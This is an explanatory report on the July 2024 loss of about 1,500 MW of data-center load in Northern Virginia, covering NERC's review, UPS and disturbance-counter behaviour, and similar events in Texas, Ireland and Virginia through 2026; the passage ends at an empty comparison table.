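# The July 2024 Northern Virginia data-center load loss and NERC's incident review

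## The fault, the lost load and the effect on the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line in Dominion Energy's territory in Northern Virginia. The failure and the automatic attempts to restore the line caused six brief voltage dips, and nearby data centers that together drew about 1,500 megawatts (MW) switched to their own backup power. The main public account is the *Incident Review* that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published on 8 January 2025.

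### Frequency, voltage and faults

The North American grid runs on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). It stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. If a power plant stops suddenly, the remaining generators slow down slightly and frequency falls. If a large block of consumption disappears, the generators receive more power than customers draw, so they speed up and frequency rises. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), a big enough deviation can damage equipment, make other equipment disconnect itself and end in a blackout. Many generators have governors, controls that automatically raise or lower output to bring frequency back to 60 Hz.

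Frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnection, a network of generators that turn in step. Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. Voltage varies more by location. Engineers express it "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.25 per unit is a quarter of normal. Heavy current in lines and transformers lowers voltage, and utilities raise it again with capacitor banks. When load disconnects, the current falls but the capacitors stay connected, so voltage rises until an operator or an automatic control switches them off.

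A fault is a short circuit, a broken wire or a similar failure. It pulls down voltage nearby until protective relays detect it and circuit breakers cut off the damaged section. Engineers call a fault "normally cleared" when this happens within the designed time, usually a few hundredths of a second. Many faults are temporary, such as when lightning jumps across an insulator or a branch touches a wire and falls away. Utilities therefore use automatic reclosing, in which the breakers re-energize the line after a short delay in case the fault has gone. If the fault remains, voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. After a set number of failed attempts, the line "locks out" and stays dead until utility staff intervene.

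### Dominion, PJM, NERC and FERC

Dominion Energy Virginia owns the line that failed. According to Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, Dominion serves 2.8 million homes and businesses in a state with the largest data-center market in the world. PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator, tells power plants across 13 states how much to produce and runs the wholesale market where they sell their power.

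NERC is a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and reviews notable disturbances on it. A federal agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), oversees it, though Reuters called NERC itself the federal regulator for grid reliability. FERC certified NERC in 2006 as the country's "Electric Reliability Organization" under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, according to NERC's April 2025 filing, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*.

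### Six faults in 82 seconds

The line's controls allowed three reclosing attempts at each end. The first attempts at the two ends happened at the same time and the others were staggered, so reclosing produced five more faults after the original one. NERC gives the time of each fault in Eastern time.

| Voltage dip | Time | Cause | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:00:23.351 | Arrester fails | 42 |
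| 2 | 19:00:23.883 | First reclosing, both ends at once | 66 |
| 3 | 19:00:39.211 | Second reclosing, end A | 58 |
| 4 | 19:00:44.630 | Second reclosing, end B | 50 |
| 5 | 19:01:39.600 | Third reclosing, end A | 66 |
| 6 | 19:01:45.016 | Third reclosing, end B | 59 |

The six voltage dips lasted 341 milliseconds in total but were deep, with voltage falling to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit in the area that lost load. The protection system detected and properly cleared every fault. Apart from the arrester, the utility's equipment worked as designed.

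Most of the lasting loss came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC traced this mainly to data-center controls that count voltage disturbances and move the load to backup after a set number. NERC's text matches the third dip to the "third automatic reclosing attempt", but its table lists it as the second attempt at one end of the line. The two agree if the simultaneous first attempt counts as two, so this small discrepancy is probably about how the attempts were counted, not when they occurred.

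### The size and location of the loss

All of the lost load was data-center load, and it was disconnected by the customers' own protection and controls, not by utility equipment. NERC put the total at approximately 1,500 MW. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) gives Dominion's more exact figure of 1,551 MW. Six days later, the Dominion zone of PJM reached a new summer peak of 23,127 MW, according to Vance (2025), a planning manager at Dominion. NERC's figure is about 6.5% of that peak.

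The voltage drop caused the data centers to disconnect, and voltage then rose. FERC reversed this sequence in a February 2025 order, which gave the lost load as 1,550 MW and said the disconnection led to "a momentary voltage drop". NERC noted the rise in a footnote to its reply.

NERC's review did not name the utility or the line, or say how many data centers were involved. More detail came out in March 2025. In *Data Center Event*, a set of NERC slides, Bauer (2025) reported that the loss was spread across 25 to 30 substations and about 60 load points, each of which shed between 2 and 85 MW. Reuters identified the line as Dominion's Ox-Possum line, near Fairfax, and reported that 60 of the more than 200 data centers in the cluster known as Data Center Alley had disconnected from the grid.

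A load point is not necessarily a whole data center, so the two figures of 60 may not describe the same thing. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *A New Threat to Power Grids*, Blunt and Hiller (2026) reported about 70 data centers. Spread over 60 load points, the 1,500 MW loss averaged 25 MW each, and the largest single loss was only 85 MW. No single site was large enough to cause a problem for the grid, but the total loss was large because dozens of sites reacted to the same dips in the same way.

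### Effects on frequency and voltage

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit, which on a 230 kV line is about 246 kV. Operators then disconnected capacitor banks in the area to bring voltage back to its normal range. Dominion later told a working group of the Virginia State Corporation Commission that this is a normal process after such an event and not an emergency procedure.

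PJM's records are consistent with that. Its summary of July operations (PJM, 2024) lists no high-voltage emergency and no minimum-generation emergency (the procedure for too much generation) that month. PJM called on synchronized reserves, which are plants standing by to raise output quickly, on 8, 18 and 21 July but not on the 10th. The notices in force on the evening of the 10th were a hot-weather alert and two local warnings about 138 kV equipment in another utility's area.

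A second PJM record is weaker evidence. NERC's rules give a grid operator 30 minutes to correct an imbalance that exceeds a set limit, and PJM's own goal is to stay within that limit for 99% of the minutes in each month. PJM met that goal in every month of 2023 and 2024 up to the event (Smith and Kimmel, 2024, *System Operations Report*). But 1% of July is more than seven hours, so a four-minute disturbance would barely change the monthly figure.

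### Was it a near-miss?

NERC judged that frequency did not rise enough to cause concern and that voltage did not reach levels that posed a reliability risk. It repeated this judgment to FERC in April 2025, and in June it described the overall impact on the grid as limited. Dominion took the same view.

Reuters gave a more alarming account, calling the event a "near-miss" in which PJM and Dominion had to scale back power plants to protect equipment and avoid a worst case of cascading outages, in which one failure sets off others across a region. The trade press went further. Grid Status, a company that tracks electricity markets, said in its analysis *Byte Blackouts* that the data centers had nearly caused a blackout. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* relied largely on Reuters and on NERC's review, so it is not independent confirmation.

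The accounts differ less on the facts than their tone suggests. NERC mentioned only the capacitor banks, but power plants almost certainly reduced output too, because generation had to fall to match the lower load. Grid Status found that the system-wide energy price fell from about $134 to $56.70 per megawatt-hour in the five-minute interval after the loss. A falling price is the usual signal for plants to produce less, so the reduction did not require an emergency order. A thunderstorm crossing the region was also cutting demand for air conditioning, although storms usually do this over hours.

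Neither Reuters nor Data Center Dynamics supported the near-miss reading with a frequency or voltage limit that the grid came close to crossing, and NERC's published measurements do not suggest one. Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, was more measured, telling Blunt and Hiller of this event and a similar one in February 2025, "It didn't cause an emergency, but I would say it caused concern."

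### What a larger loss could do

Bryson worried about larger losses and asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW were lost. Alison Silverstein, a former senior adviser to the chairman of FERC, told Reuters that data centers behaving this way could cause cascading outages across a whole region. Her warning was about what could happen in future, so it does not contradict NERC's finding about the July 2024 event. NERC also warned that the risk could grow quickly along with data-center load.

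A sudden loss of load can lead to a cascade by raising frequency or voltage. If frequency rises far enough, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and if too many do, the surplus of generation becomes a shortage. Mark Lauby, NERC's chief engineer, raised the risk of trips across the system with FERC in April 2025, according to ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. Voltage may be the more pressing risk around Northern Virginia, because an entire interconnection absorbs a change in frequency, while the rise in voltage is concentrated near the lost load. High voltage can itself drive more data centers to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that this happened in the same area, in a loss of about 3,800 MW that raised frequency to 60.092 Hz.

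Reconnecting the load caused no significant problems in July 2024, but NERC cautioned that a large load returning in an uncontrolled way could disrupt both voltage and the balance of supply and demand.

It is unclear how large a loss the Virginia grid could withstand. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once would put its system at risk of failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. That number does not apply to Virginia, because Texas has its own, much smaller interconnection, where the same loss changes frequency more. The Virginia State Corporation Commission reported that, as of November 2025, Dominion was still modeling worst-case losses to find its own thresholds.

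### Why planners prepared for losing generation

Planners have long assumed that a sudden, large loss would be a loss of supply. More than 1,000 MW from a big power plant can depend on a few pieces of equipment, so one failure can remove it. Demand used to come from a great many customers who had no reason to disconnect at the same moment. A fault might black out a neighborhood, but it would not make customers across a whole county disconnect themselves. According to NERC, the grid had not historically lost this much load at once in response to a fault. NERC compared the event's effect on the balance of supply and demand to that of a large nuclear plant coming online immediately and unexpectedly.

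On 8 July 2024, two days before the data centers switched to backup power, PJM had the more familiar problem of generating units tripping. It called on 3,234 MW of synchronized reserves, an established product for such events, to raise output or cut demand. Smith and Kimmel recorded that the assigned resources delivered less than half of what PJM expected. Grid Status argued that operators have far fewer options when frequency is too high, since PJM cannot order customers to consume more on short notice. Batteries could help by charging, but PJM had only about 400 MW of them installed in early 2025.

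Operators can still turn plants down, and governors begin to do so automatically. Conditions probably helped here, because at seven o'clock on a hot July evening many plants are running well above their minimum output and have room to reduce it. The same loss would be harder to absorb on a mild spring night, when fewer plants are online and most are already near their minimum.

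## Why the data centers switched to backup power and stayed there

The voltage dips on 10 July were deep enough to justify switching a data center to stored energy for a few seconds. But most of the lost load then stayed off the grid for hours, mainly because of the controls that count dips.

### From the power line to the server

*Grid Impacts and Opportunities from Large Digital Dynamic Loads* (Ross, 2025) shows a typical large data center in which transformers reduce the voltage from 230 kV to 13.8 kV and then to 480 V. Computing and other electronics use about 85% of the power, cooling motors use about 10%, and lighting and other support equipment use the rest.

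An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually sits between the 480-volt supply and the servers, and carries the load from stored energy when something disturbs grid power. A common design converts alternating current to direct current and back, with a battery connected in the middle. Servers need nearly constant power, so the UPS draws more current when voltage falls. If voltage falls too far, the UPS reaches its current limit and the battery takes over. Schneider Electric, which makes these units, said at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) that its traditional models switch fully to battery at 0.5 per unit, if not sooner. On 10 July, voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit.

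### The ITIC curve

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told NERC that its members' designs follow the ITIC curve, according to Bauer. The curve is a guideline showing which voltage disturbances most computer equipment can tolerate without interruption. Anderson (2025), in *50 Years of Learning from Disturbance Ride-Through*, traces it to a 1977 curve from the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association. That group later became the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which issued the updated version in 1996.

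In the note published with the curve, ITI (2022) gives these limits for low voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long most equipment can tolerate it |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | Indefinitely |
| 80% | Up to 10 seconds |
| 70% | Up to 0.5 seconds |
| Severe sag or complete interruption | Up to 20 milliseconds |

All six dips went well below 70% and lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, two to three times the 20-millisecond limit. ITI calls this part of the chart the "no damage region," meaning that equipment should survive but isn't expected to keep working normally. A data center designed to the curve would therefore have needed its UPS for all six. Measurements support this. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reports that computer equipment typically drops out at around 50% to 70% of nominal voltage, depending on how long the dip lasts.

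The comparison is only approximate. The curve applies to 120-volt equipment, while NERC's figures describe the faulted phase of the grid. Transformers and wiring change a voltage dip as it passes through a building, and EPRI Journal's *Large Load Ride-Through for Data Centers* (2026) warns that the dip can be worse at the equipment than at the grid connection. ITI also states that the curve is not a design specification.

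A bigger limitation is that the curve covers one disturbance at a time. ITI assumes that equipment has fully recovered before the next one begins, but on 10 July the second dip started about half a second after the first ended. The curve doesn't specify how many dips are too many or when a data center should return to the grid. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), designers normally use it to protect equipment inside the facility. It was never a standard for how large customers should operate on the grid.

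### Why cooling matters

Servers overheat without cooling, even if they still have power. The Data Center Coalition told NERC that cooling is critical after a voltage disturbance. EPRI Journal explains that a UPS may protect pumps and fans but often not the chillers, which produce the cold water. A voltage dip can shut down a chiller, and in a modern AI data center even a brief interruption can push temperatures past their limits.

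This gives operators a reason to distrust a grid supply that keeps dipping, even if their batteries are handling the dips. It also means that better UPS settings may not keep a whole facility connected. *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (Smolaks, 2026) describes a proposal to install a UPS large enough for the entire data center. EPRI Journal lists cheaper options, including chillers that restart quickly and motor drives with better settings for voltage dips.

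### Battery and diesel UPS systems

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the main responses in the event came from battery UPS systems, diesel rotary UPS systems and disturbance counters.

Some data centers use centralized battery units of about 2 to 5 MW each. Others put much smaller units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. Both designs carry the load through a voltage dip and return it to the grid once the voltage recovers. If the grid stays down, the battery lasts long enough for a backup generator to start.

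How quickly a UPS returns the load to the grid depends on its settings. Schneider's traditional units stay on battery until voltage has been stable for one second, then return the load gradually, over 10 seconds by default. NERC did not report which brands or settings were in use on 10 July, but its timestamps allow a rough estimate. With Schneider's defaults, the load would have fully returned about four seconds before the third dip. It would also have returned within about 11 seconds of the sixth and last dip, so an ordinary battery UPS does not explain a loss that lasted for hours.

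A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel. When voltage dips, the flywheel drives a generator while a diesel engine starts, and a clutch then connects the engine. The system is slow to return to the grid, and staff usually have to switch it back by hand.

Diesel rotary UPS systems could explain a long loss, but the timing suggests they played a smaller part. They would normally transfer at the first dip, and most of the lasting loss came at the third. By NERC's figures, all the other dips combined account for only about 240 MW.

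### The disturbance counter

Bauer's slides show that NERC's investigators were initially puzzled that the load had not come back. The Data Center Coalition gave them an important clue by explaining that data centers "lock out" after a number of events within a set period. Bauer summarized this as a three-strikes rule.

NERC found that the counter is typically set to three disturbances within one minute. At the third, the control moves the data center to backup power, where it stays until staff reconnect it manually. Owners can use such a counter with either centralized or rack-level UPS systems. NERC did not explain why owners chose three. A likely reason is that repeated dips drain batteries, disrupt cooling and may signal a longer outage.

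Applied to NERC's timestamps, the rule gives this result:

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3: transfer to backup |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

The counter trips at the third voltage dip, which is when about 1,260 MW of load left the grid. NERC numbers the reclosing attempts inconsistently, but that doesn't affect this account because the counter registers only dips.

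Small changes to the rule would have produced very different results. The following figures are arithmetic on NERC's timestamps, not NERC's own findings:

| Counter setting | Result on 10 July |
|---|---|
| Three dips in 60 seconds | Transfers at the third dip |
| Four dips in 60 seconds | Transfers at the fourth dip, 5.4 seconds later |
| Five dips in 60 seconds | Does not transfer |
| Three dips in 15 seconds | Does not transfer |
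| Three dips in 60 seconds, ignoring any of six cycles or less | Does not transfer |

Raising the limit from three dips to four would have made almost no difference, but raising it to five would have prevented the transfer. Cheerla reports that some facilities have since changed their counters, for example to count only dips that last longer than six cycles and fall below 0.85 per unit, which is similar to the last setting in the table. None of the dips on 10 July would have counted, because none lasted longer than six cycles (100 milliseconds).

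The utility could also have avoided the problem by changing how the line reclosed. If the third dip and all later ones had come 45 seconds later, there would never have been more than two in any minute, but the line would have stayed out of service longer whenever a temporary fault outlasted the first reclosing attempt. Allowing only one attempt would have limited the dips to two, but the line would then have locked out after some faults when a later attempt could have succeeded. Reclosing both ends of the line simultaneously every time would not have helped, because the third dip would still have come 15.9 seconds after the first.

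The load stayed off for so long because operators had to reconnect the data centers manually. Cheerla notes that backup generators typically have to run for 20 to 30 minutes before a facility can reconnect. At the NERC conference, Katelynn Vance of Dominion said that the load took more than three hours to return in both this event and the next one. In later events, most of it returned within about 1 to 15 minutes.

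### How individual data centers responded

Site measurements support the counter explanation, but they also show that many data centers did not stay on backup power. *Data Center 1.5GW Load Transfer & Resulting BES Instability* (Nakamura, 2026) presents data from 29 of the 70 affected data centers. Ten moved to backup after the third dip and stayed there, seven transferred and then recovered, and 12 rode through the dips.

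This is the most detailed public count of the responses, but it covers only the 29 sites that had meters made by Powerside, Nakamura's employer. Those sites may not represent the other 41. Nakamura also counted data centers rather than megawatts, so the ten that stayed on backup could account for much more or much less than a third of the load.

Vance found a similar pattern in Dominion's load losses. Some data centers rode through regardless of their distance from the fault. Others responded differently from sites that belonged to the same company, even when the voltage dips were similar, so design and settings clearly mattered as well as voltage.

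A later event in Ohio gives more direct evidence about counters. Cheerla, drawing on a draft NERC white paper, describes a site that did not reduce its load during four voltage dips below 0.9 per unit, because its controls counted dips differently.

### Too sensitive, or badly coordinated?

Engineers disagree about what is wrong with this arrangement. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, blamed the data centers' settings after the larger loss of July 2026. PJM quoted him as saying that the data centers are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like" and disconnect too early. He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose inverters (the electronics that connect them to the grid) were once set to disconnect during minor disturbances. On this view, each data center should tolerate deeper, longer or more frequent voltage dips.

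In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, rejects that diagnosis of the 2024 event. He argues that the utility's reclosing and the data centers' counters each worked as their owners intended, but were "two protection schemes that were never coordinated with each other". Data-center companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so many sites reacted at once.

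Savalia recommends that data-center owners set their controls to fit the reclosing sequences that utilities use, and remove counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours. Savalia also recommends that utilities publish those sequences, because owners need to know them to set their controls accordingly.

The 2024 evidence favors Savalia's view because, although the dips were severe, most of the lasting loss depended on how a three-dip counter interacted with the timing of the reclosing. The 2026 event fits Bernabeu's view better. PJM described a single fault followed by an initial loss of 2,970 MW, and one dip cannot trip a counter set to three. Savalia calls the two events the same failure mode, which is true only if "coordination" also includes how a UPS responds to a single fault.

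The remedies overlap in practice. Dominion now requires new customers above 50 MW to ride through six voltage dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds, a higher tolerance based on the utility's own reclosing practice.

The data-center industry disputes how much tolerance is feasible. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), filed with ERCOT in Texas, the Data Center Coalition argued that companies install UPS systems to protect equipment, not to support the grid. It said that even advanced data centers typically have backup energy for only part of their load, and that some of ERCOT's proposed requirements were several years from being achievable. The coalition preferred solutions on the grid itself, such as batteries, and pointed out that ERCOT had raised its limit for a sudden loss of load from 2,600 to 3,400 MW after studying what battery storage could do.

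Schneider's presentation suggests that at least part of the problem is easier to fix. The company described updated UPS software that restores 90% of the load within 0.3 seconds after a short, deep dip. The dips of 10 July were within the range the software covers. But software for one manufacturer's UPS does not protect a chiller or remove a counter elsewhere in the building, so it remains unclear whether whole facilities can comply.

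Anderson, who works at the Arizona utility Salt River Project, sees a precedent in the semiconductor industry. In the 1990s, voltage dips were causing expensive shutdowns at chip factories, including one that cost $1.5 million. Utilities could not promise perfect power, so the parties held a series of workshops and in 1999 produced a standard for how well chipmaking equipment should tolerate dips. The incentives were different, though, because chipmakers lost money whenever their equipment stopped, while a data center that switches successfully to backup keeps running. Savalia says a data center loses nothing by switching to battery, whereas a dropped rack is disastrous.

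### What NERC did not establish

NERC based its explanation on the timing of the loss and on discussions with data-center owners. The review does not break down the 1,500 MW by type of UPS or give the amount that was behind disturbance counters. It also names no facilities, so outsiders cannot compare a particular site's settings with its response. Dominion had detailed records for the transmission system, but Vance said these were not enough to determine what individual data centers did. That requires high-resolution meters at each customer's connection, which Dominion had at only 51 data centers.

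The review does not give a figure for how much of the lost load came from AI. Bauer cited AI as a reason to expect rapid growth in electricity demand, not as a cause of the event. NERC's explanation would apply equally to a data center training AI models or storing email, because UPS controls and counters respond to voltage regardless of what the servers are computing.

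## Other sudden load losses, from Texas in 2022 to Virginia in 2026

Texas lost about the same amount of load 19 months before the July 2024 event, although NERC stated in its review of the event that the grid had not historically lost so much at once in response to a fault. Since July 2024, Northern Virginia has had another loss of that size and one more than twice as large.

### West Texas, December 2022

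At 3:50 a.m. on 7 December 2022, a series of faults hit a 138 kV substation in West Texas. Reuters attributed the event to a failed transformer. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, adds that a circuit breaker also failed, so one fault took 19 cycles (about 317 milliseconds) to clear. That is nearly five times as long as the longest dip in Virginia in July 2024.

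Hundreds of customers cut their consumption while voltage was low. Gravois, who analyzes disturbances at ERCOT, puts the loss at about 1,560 MW, while Reuters reported nearly 1,700 MW. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover, and 112 MW of generation tripped. The frequency rise was five times that of July 2024, when a much larger interconnection lost nearly the same amount of load.

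Gravois's breakdown covers 373 customer sites, 193 of which lost less than 2 MW each. Oil and gas facilities lost the most load of any category, about 420 MW at 24 sites. Ten large electronic loads, all of them cryptocurrency mines as far as ERCOT knew, lost about 162 MW, a tenth of the total.

NERC's statement is too broad. In the same review, NERC acknowledges similar incidents in other interconnections, involving cryptocurrency miners and oil and gas loads. A narrower version of the claim holds up better. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* that planners have always expected some load to drop off after a major disturbance. Texas lost 1,560 MW after a breaker failed and voltage stayed low for about a third of a second, whereas Virginia lost nearly as much, all of it from data centers, even though the utility's protection worked properly.

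### Cryptocurrency mines without backup power

Texas has also had many smaller load losses at cryptocurrency mines, which NERC (2026) reviewed in January 2026. According to Wharton's (2026) summary in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*, ERCOT experienced 26 load losses after normally cleared faults. Miners disconnected when voltage fell to about 0.7 per unit, and the affected mines lost 17% to 95% of their consumption. RTO Insider's *NERC Report Discusses Crypto Ride-through in Texas* (2026) reproduces a chart of such events from January 2023 to September 2025.

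A mine consists mostly of specialized computers that run continuously to earn cryptocurrency. Meier (2025), in *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*, notes that these machines have no UPS, no backup generation and no special ability to ride through voltage dips. A mine therefore stops computing when it loses voltage, and it can drop off the grid at the first dip without a disturbance counter triggering the disconnection.

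A mine also takes longer to return than a data center with an ordinary battery UPS. It has to stabilize its power supplies, boot its computers, start the mining software and bring its cooling back to normal (Davies, 2026, *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned*). This takes anywhere from a few minutes to much longer. The gradual restart helps grid operators because demand doesn't jump back all at once.

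Davies also reports that some mines were far more sensitive than their computers required. Most faults affect one of the three phases of the power supply, and the resulting imbalance can make a relay disconnect the entire mine. Some cooling motors were set to trip when voltage fell to 0.96 per unit, only 4% below normal, and that could shut down the whole facility.

On 29 October 2024, two mines in Far West Texas experienced the same voltage dip, to 0.628 per unit, but one lost its entire load of 68 MW while the other lost only 22% of its 34 MW. Gravois found this difference puzzling and suspected that some mines had protection against imbalance between phases. NERC's later findings support that explanation.

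Three-phase faults are rarer but cause larger load losses. On 22 May 2024, such faults on 345 kV lines cut the combined load of four mines in Central Texas by 432 MW, or two-thirds. Gravois estimated that a three-phase fault during high consumption could cut load by 1,000 MW or more in Far West Texas alone.

Published counts of these events overlap, so they should not be added together. Reuters found more than 30 "near-miss incidents" in ERCOT's filings since 2020. Gravois lists 13 events from 2020 to 2023, but eight involved a single industrial customer on the Texas coast. He lists another 24 from November 2023 onward, all at mines. In four of those, the mines lost the line that supplied them, so the events were not ride-through failures. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) counts 25 mining losses of 100 to 400 MW in Texas and the Eastern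 Interconnection over roughly the same period.

### Ireland

Irish data centers have disconnected in much the same way, on a far smaller grid. EirGrid and SONI's *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025) describes four faults after which data centers shed 74 MW in January 2022, 204 MW in December 2022, 321 MW in January 2025 and 387 MW in May 2025. The May 2025 loss was 52% of all data-center demand in Ireland at the time, and it raised frequency to 50.341 Hz on a system that runs at 50 Hz. That rise was about seven times the one in July 2024, although only a quarter as much load was lost.

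The May 2025 loss immediately followed a single cable fault, so counters set to trigger after three dips can't explain it. Meier attributes the Irish losses to voltage settings that moved load to the UPS. The Irish events therefore show that UPS behavior alone can cause a large loss.

### Virginia, February 2025

On 17 February 2025, data centers in Dominion's zone again moved about 1,500 MW of load to backup power, according to PJM. Much less is known about this event than about the July 2024 one. PJM and Dominion's later presentations do not give the cause of the fault, the depth of the dips or the peak frequency. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that summarizes press coverage, reports that about 40 data centers switched to backup after a fault on a high-voltage line.

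Vance said in her presentation at NERC's February 2026 conference that every load transfer since July 2024 had followed a line lockout, and that all the transmission protection had worked as designed. If February 2025 was the second of those events, as seems likely, its load took more than three hours to return, which is consistent with disturbance counters.

Smaller events elsewhere that winter also suggest that counters contributed to load losses. Meier describes two faults in the territory of AEP, another large utility. In February 2025 a crane struck a transmission line, and in March an oversized train hit distribution wires and pushed them into a transmission line. Several data centers and mines rode through, but in the March event an 80 MW data center tripped after the second reclosing attempt, which would have been the third dip, counting the original fault.

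NERC's 2026 State of Reliability counted two data-center losses of more than 1,000 MW during 2025, and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. The February loss was presumably one of the two, but the other is harder to identify. Vance said Dominion's events since July 2024 ranged from 500 to 1,700 MW, and 1,700 MW is higher than PJM's figure for either known event. Virginia may have had another large loss that neither company has described publicly, or Dominion may have measured the February loss differently.

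### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The largest load transfer PJM had ever experienced began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Each phase of the line had two conductors side by side. One conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it to a support structure, causing a fault between two phases. In preliminary findings presented with Wharton's slides, Dominion attributed the failure to overheating from improperly tightened bolts.

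Data centers transferred to backup power in both of Dominion's main clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Dominion recorded an initial loss of 2,970 MW and a secondary loss of 1,099 MW. Across PJM, load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, about twice the increase in July 2024, after a load loss two and a half times as large.

PJM ordered power plants to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. Dominion disconnected capacitor banks and switched on reactors, which lower voltage. Customers returned their load within 30 minutes, much sooner than in July 2024. PJM reported no significant reliability impacts. According to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), existing controls restored normal conditions but took longer than usual because the change was so large.

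The two drops total 4,069 MW, but the net loss was 3,779 MW in PJM's data and 3,869 MW in Dominion's. Neither company explains the difference. Some of the data centers in the initial drop may have returned to the grid before others left, and demand elsewhere in PJM may have risen slightly during the same minute. Early figures of about 3,000 MW, including the one in Power Magazine, are close to the initial drop alone.

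### Did disturbance counters cause the initial drop?

PJM's account of a single fault seemed to rule out disturbance counters, but Dominion's timeline gives a different picture. The line reclosed several times, on almost exactly the same schedule as in July 2024:

| Time on 22 July 2026 | Seconds after first fault | Event | Same step in July 2024 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | 0 | Line trips, recloses immediately and trips again | 0 and 0.5 |
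| 07:56:25 | 16 | One end recloses and reopens | 15.9 |
| 07:56:30 | 21 | Other end recloses and reopens | 21.3 |
| 07:56:33 | 24 | Dominion records loss of 2,970 MW | Most lasting loss came at 15.9 |
| 07:57:25 | 76 | One end recloses and locks out | 76.2 |
| 07:57:30 | 81 | Other end recloses and locks out | 81.7 |
| 07:57:40 | 91 | Dominion records loss of 1,099 MW | No matching loss |

By the time Dominion recorded the 2,970 MW loss, the data centers had probably experienced four dips. A counter set to trip after three dips within a minute would have tripped at 07:56:25. PJM's data on power flows to neighboring regions fit this timing. Net exports were still 2,119 MW six seconds after the first fault but had risen to 5,304 MW by 07:56:45, as power the data centers had been using flowed elsewhere. Dominion concluded that load transferred "during the reclosing events".

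This is an inference from timestamps, as neither company has said that counters were responsible. The recorded loss came eight seconds after the third dip, rather than at the same time as in 2024, though a delay in the data could explain the difference. Dominion's timeline also lists what appear to be three capacitor banks at 07:56:10, one second after the first fault. If those banks switched off because of high voltage, some load had probably disconnected by then, which a counter set to three would not explain.

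The return within 30 minutes is also ambiguous. It was much faster than in July 2024, but staff who now know what to expect could reconnect a site in that time. Counters probably contributed, along with UPS systems that reacted to individual dips. The event is therefore weaker evidence that the data centers are simply too sensitive, as Bernabeu believes, than PJM's account of a single fault suggested.

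### Did high voltage cause the second drop?

PJM and Dominion attribute the 1,099 MW drop to the high voltage that followed the initial loss. That would be worrying because each loss could help cause the next.

But the line also reclosed 15 and 10 seconds before the second drop, which would have caused two more dips. Shamseldein and colleagues note that data centers sometimes respond several seconds after a disturbance, for example because cooling equipment fails, so the delay doesn't rule out the reclosing as a cause. A counter with a window slightly longer than a minute could also have tripped then.

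The size of the voltage rise is another reason for doubt. The scale on PJM's chart of 230 kV voltages at six substations ends at 244 kV, or about 1.06 per unit. Voltage reached 1.07 per unit in July 2024, and NERC did not report a second wave. Schneider Electric told the NERC conference that its traditional UPS models switch to battery on high voltage only at 1.15 per unit or above. Still, voltage may have been higher at some data centers than at those substations, and other equipment may have lower limits.

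The July 2024 event also provides some evidence for the high-voltage explanation. The last two reclosing attempts came at the same points in the sequence, yet all the dips other than the third accounted for only about 240 MW of the loss. Reclosing alone would therefore need to have had a much larger effect in 2026, even allowing for the growth in data-center load.

The timing of the second drop is uncertain. PJM's load reached its low of 96,205 MW at 07:56:45, 55 seconds before Dominion recorded the second drop. If all the load had dropped by then, the later reclosing attempts could not have caused the loss, and high voltage becomes a more likely cause. If Dominion's time is right, PJM's load should have fallen further at 07:57:40, unless other data centers had already begun to return. High voltage may well have contributed, but the published data do not establish it as the main cause. Measurements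 from individual data centers could settle this by showing whether each site dropped off the grid after a voltage dip or during the period of high voltage.

Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026, but does not appear to have published it. Its slides mention the analysis in connection with the failed conductor, so it may not cover the data centers' behavior. PJM and Dominion were also jointly reviewing the event and its effects on the grid.

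### The main events compared

The peak frequencies below depend on the size of each grid as well as the size of the loss.

| Event | Trigger | Load lost (MW) | Peak frequency (Hz) | Time for load to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
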